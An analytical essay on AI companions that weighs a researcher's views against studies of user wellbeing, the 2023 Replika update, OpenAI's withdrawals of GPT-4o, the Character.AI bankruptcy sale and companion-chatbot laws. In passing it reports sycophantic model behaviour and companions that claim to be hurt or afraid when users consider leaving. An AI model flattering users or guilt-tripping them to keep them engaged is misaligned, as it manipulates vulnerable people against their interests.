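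Participants hardly used ChatGPT for companionship, and 84 per cent used it most often for productivity. Some of those who gave it up said they asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues, and they seem to have benefited from the contact. The experiment had weaknesses, since everyone knew which group they were in and more of the one-day group dropped out. It also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone deeply attached to a companion, who might grieve if they went two weeks without it.

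Overall, the studies don't suggest that chatbots damage the average user's life. The effects are small in both directions, though an average near zero could hide some people who benefit a lot and others who suffer, as Devlin's view would predict. But Zhao and colleagues' result is a problem for her test. Their participants had no obvious reason to think that asking ChatGPT for a recipe was making them lonelier, and they found out only by stopping. A user of an AI companion who reports being happy may be right, but she is comparing her life with how she felt before the last conversation, and can't easily tell how she would have felt without the app.

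### Devlin's caution about evidence

The lack of company records weakens both the case against AI companions and Devlin's own case. Her claim that many users describe positive experiences relies on forums and users' own reports. But forum posts also describe bad experiences. The UK AI Security Institute found that posts on a Character.AI forum rose to more than 30 times their usual rate during one outage, and that many people posting during outages described anxiety, disrupted sleep or other signs of withdrawal.

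She has also become sceptical of experiments, according to the hosts' summary of *The Illusion of Neutral Technology*, an openDemocracy podcast she appeared on in November 2026. They write that she no longer believes in the "absolute objectivity of the scientific method", because controlled laboratory experiments miss how people really use technology. She may have put it more carefully herself.

This is a fair criticism of a 15-minute session with an unfamiliar chatbot. It also partly applies to the OpenAI and MIT trial, since few people talk to ChatGPT about a topic a researcher has set for the day. It is much less convincing against Zhao and colleagues, whose participants carried on with their ordinary lives. Interviews and forum posts, however detailed, can't separate the effect of a companion from the circumstances that led someone to it. Devlin relies on large studies elsewhere. In July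 she dismissed the UK's planned social media ban for under-16s as "vibes-based rather than evidence-based" and cited research that followed 100,000 Australian children.

### What an AI friend or partner can provide

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question. Devlin is one of its about sixty authors, so its arguments are not all necessarily hers. The paper starts from the idea that people expect different things from different relationships. A plumber may charge for help, for example, but a friend should not. It sorts these expectations into four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating (romance and sex). Friendship depends mainly on care, and a long-term romantic relationship on care and mating.

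An AI system can do much of what caring people do. It can listen at four in the morning, it doesn't tire of hearing the same worry, and some people find its replies more empathetic than those of human carers. Shy people or those who fear rejection could use it to practise talking about feelings. Earp and colleagues think that for isolated people the benefits could substantially outweigh the concerns.

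But by care they mean wanting to meet someone's needs for that person's own sake. They assume that current systems aren't sentient, so an AI friend can't want anything for the user's sake, feel empathy or desire, or be vulnerable in return. The user and the AI can't grow together through difficulties they both feel. Even the AI's patience may be worth less than a person's, because a human friend who gives up an evening is giving up scarce time.

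Earp and colleagues compare the arrangement to a family with a nanny. The parents pay her to look after the child, but she may come to love the child, as the parents certainly do. If they can no longer afford the nanny, they will try to soften the parting. The user of an AI companion also pays a company, but the companion can't love her, and the company has no reason to care about her beyond keeping her as a customer.

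This view is more guarded than the one Devlin gave Byline Times a year later, when she compared an AI companion to a character in a novel. Readers don't usually believe that a character such as Mr Darcy has their interests at heart, but Earp and colleagues worry that users may believe this of a companion and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. Reminding users that the companion doesn't care about them might protect them, but it could also spoil the comfort they came for.

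They also worry that people who get used to a companion's endless patience will lose patience with each other. As a remedy, they consider a companion that is sometimes unavailable or grumpy, like Devlin's earlier suggestion that designers could give a robot lover some needs. But a companion that acts as if it has needs may draw the user into spending time and money on meeting them, especially if she already feels responsible for it.

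## Company control and regulation of AI companions

Devlin is more critical of the companies that sell AI companions than of the people who use them. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults. He explained that the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults". In Wired, Devlin called this "emotional commodification", meaning that the company was making money from people's feelings and desires. Becher (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*, repeats the phrase without naming her and gives grounds for suspecting a commercial motive. OpenAI had annual revenue of about $13 billion and had committed to spending $1 trillion over five years.

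OpenAI planned to launch an erotic feature for ChatGPT in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The software that estimated users' ages got about one in ten wrong. Advisers warned of unhealthy attachments, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach". Some investors thought the feature risked OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside". The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

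Devlin may have been right about why OpenAI wanted the feature, but commercial caution also helped stop it. Her criticism fits Replika better. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that the subscription needed for a romantic companion cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

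### Consent and the business model

Devlin's broader complaint is about power. She told Byline Times in July 2026 that technology is never neutral, because people build it for a purpose and somebody has to pay for it. She said a "tiny handful of companies" controls the main AI systems, and that AI is "being used on us without our consent" because it is switched on by default in operating systems and search engines. She cited a report from her institute in which 70 per cent of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI.

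Those remarks were about AI in general. They fit unwanted AI summaries above search results, but people choose to download Replika. For companion users, consent becomes a problem later, if the company replaces the companion they chose with a different one. They haven't agreed to the new one, and by then they may be too attached to leave.

Other critics go further. James Muldoon, who studies the AI industry, argues in *Cruel Companionship* (2025), written with Jul Parke, that companion apps exploit loneliness and commodify intimacy. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that robot pets mostly benefit old people by deluding them about what the pet is, and that building machines for that purpose is unethical. Better company behaviour would satisfy much of Devlin's complaint but not Sparrow's, because a scrupulous firm would still be selling the delusion.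 Devlin would presumably reply that many users aren't deluded, which is true of some users but not of those who say "my one is real".

The journalist Wendy Grossman's *Intimacy capitalism* (net.wars, 2026) contrasts Devlin with critics of the AI companion business model. The title comes from a talk by Sue-Anne Teo at the We Robot conference, where she used the phrase for a mix of humanlike design, profit-seeking, data collection and manipulative interfaces. Teo described a subscription service that ends the relationship when the user stops paying. Grossman compared the company's hold over its users to that of a spirit medium over the bereaved, and Teo replied that mediums can't operate at scale.

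Grossman describes Devlin as a psychologist who speaks "more positively" about these relationships and whose job does not include business models. Devlin is a computer scientist, and she had attacked OpenAI's commercial motives six months earlier, so Grossman overstates the contrast between her views and concern about business models. But Grossman is right that business models drive the design of chatbots. Happily married users have told Devlin that they enjoy their companions, which is some evidence of how they are doing now but not of what the company will do next year.

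### The Replika update of 2023

Devlin doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the best-known cases of a company changing or withdrawing a chatbot that people were attached to, but they are directly relevant to her concern about power. The Replika case is the best documented.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka, which makes Replika, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users worldwide. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the Italian order. But according to PC Gamer, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that Replika's original purpose was platonic companionship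 and that the company wanted to keep it safe.

Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app. Early that February she began to rebuff him. Other users who made sexual advances got the reply "let's change the subject". Many described heartbreak on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. One user apologised to a companion for being unable to delete it, giving the reason as "too selfish, too weak, or love you too much".

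Luka at first refused to reverse the change, but on 24 March it let anyone who had signed up before 1 February switch back to the old version. ThePrint reported that Kuyda acknowledged to users that the "abrupt change was incredibly hurtful".

De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction by using software to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts. The forums did not become more negative in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, users blamed changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described having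 lost it altogether.

This is good evidence that the update caused distress, but upset people post more than others, so we can't infer from the counts how many of Replika's roughly 2.5 million active users were grieving.

In one survey from the same paper, 120 Replika users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Luka's chief executive had helped recruit these users through the company's official channels, so they were probably keener on Replika than most users.

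In an experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them reported mourning that averaged 51, against 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. When the company also let users return to the old version, mourning after the cold update fell to 39. Another experiment, with 302 users, tested an improvement that let the companion talk to thousands more people at once, though it was also "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Mourning averaged 40, against 14 with no change. People often predict their own feelings badly, so reactions to real updates may differ. The results suggest that a company can hurt its users without taking anything away, and that letting them return to the old version reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

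Luka had a serious reason to act, since an app shouldn't let children reach sexual content. But it could have protected them without a sudden change for every adult. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* proposes a useful standard, which is whether people end up worse off than they would have been with a more responsibly designed product. Luka could have kept minors out, given adults some notice and let existing users keep the companions they had. Seven weeks later it let those users have their old companions back, so much of the distress was probably avoidable.

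### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI went through something similar with GPT-4o, the model that many attached ChatGPT users preferred. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o. Users protested, and Altman restored it for paying customers within days, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. At the end of January 2026, the company announced, with about two weeks' notice, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

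OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models had incorporated what people liked about it, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1 per cent was about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. The real number was probably higher, since ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users a few months earlier.

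Safety is also relevant to the retirement, though the company's announcement gave other reasons for it. Critics had called a version of GPT-4o nearly sycophantic. The newer models had guardrails meant to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship GPT-4o's admirers had formed. A less warm chatbot may well protect someone whose delusions a flattering one would feed, but it is a loss to someone who relied on the old model and was doing fine. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could feel something like grief for a friend.

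GPT-5.1 was one of two replacements that OpenAI said users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company that improves its models every few months will keep retiring old ones, and anyone attached to a model should expect to lose it. Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o on their own computers through OpenAI's service for programmers, where the model was still available. Its availability there suggests that OpenAI could have kept it going for the people who wanted it, at some cost and with some of the old risks.

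### The sale of Character.AI

Companies can also fail. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million, as the buyer of its app, brand and AI models (Dent, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, 2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The chief executive, Colin Adams, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform would keep running and that the new owner was committed to its safety standards.

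The most contentious part of the sale is the users' conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the data includes intimate chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was less than three weeks old and backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Character.AI tried to keep the backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of the bid. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sale goes through.

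This is probably the clearest support for Devlin's point about consent. A teenager who told a chatbot her secrets in 2024 could not have agreed to share them with a company that did not exist until November 2026.

### Devlin's remedies

Most of the remedies Devlin has proposed are for social media. When Byline Times asked about the UK government's plan to ban under-16s from it, she suggested changing the algorithms that choose what people see, ending infinite scroll so that sessions have a natural end, and stopping videos from playing automatically. She also said that fines were "infinitesimally small" compared with tech companies' income, and that the regulators Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office moved too slowly. Her call for critical AI literacy does apply to chatbots. She wants schools and others to teach people how these systems work and how they can manipulate. On companions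 themselves, the Plutopia News Network hosts summarise her as wanting "thoughtful regulation that holds tech companies accountable", but their summary doesn't specify what that regulation would involve.

Devlin's design remedies need adapting for AI companions, which have no feed to scroll. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites reports of companions that describe themselves as hurt or afraid when a user thinks of leaving. A rule against this would serve much the same purpose as a rule against infinite scroll. The paper also notes that some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved out if their owner had looked after them well. A company that has to retire a companion could at least write a considerate farewell for it.

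The Replika case complicates her wish for faster regulators and larger fines. The Italian authority moved quickly and threatened a fine that a small company could hardly ignore. If De Freitas and colleagues are right about the cause, Luka then complied in a way that hurt many adults. This suggests that even when regulators act quickly, their orders should deal with existing users as well as the danger they target. AI literacy wouldn't have helped much either, since many of the people who grieved knew they were talking to software.

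Devlin opposes the under-16s ban for several reasons besides the evidence. She said Australian children had easily got round their country's ban. She also said that age checks would give biometric data to private companies, that isolated children might end up in nastier parts of the internet, and that children would get full access at 16 with no practice.

The Australian study she cited is most likely *Social Media Use and Well-Being Across Adolescent Development*, which Singh and colleagues published in 2026. It followed 100,991 pupils over three years and only partly supports her. Moderate users generally had the best well-being. Older teenagers who used no social media tended to do worse, which counts against a blanket ban. The heaviest users also tended to do worse, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that the study "did not see the harms that are claimed". The study was observational,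 so unhappy teenagers may simply have used social media more, and it did not examine AI companions.

Devlin's objection to age checks is harder to defend for companions than for social media. Replika's trouble in Italy began because children could reach sexual content, and a company can't block children from that content while allowing it for adults unless it has some idea which users are children. OpenAI's error rate of one in ten shows how badly the less intrusive method can work.

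### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly focused on suicide, deception and children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if they might think it is human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue, which is the sort of accountability Devlin seems to want. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users, and to remind users of any age that they are not talking to a human.

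The EU's AI Act prohibits AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires companies to make clear when someone is dealing with a machine. The UK's Online Safety Act covers services where users share chatbots they have made, but Parliament did not design it for private conversations between a person and a company's own chatbot. Ministers said in early 2026 that they would close that gap.

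None of these provisions would have required Luka to warn its users or OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. An older EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, comes closer. It covers apps and online services generally, and lets a company change a continuing service only if the contract gives a valid reason. If the change leaves customers noticeably worse off, the company must tell them reasonably in advance. They can cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

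That exception gives companies a reason to offer what reduced mourning in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. The right to cancel is much less useful to someone like Butterworth, who wanted Lily Rose back more than a refund.
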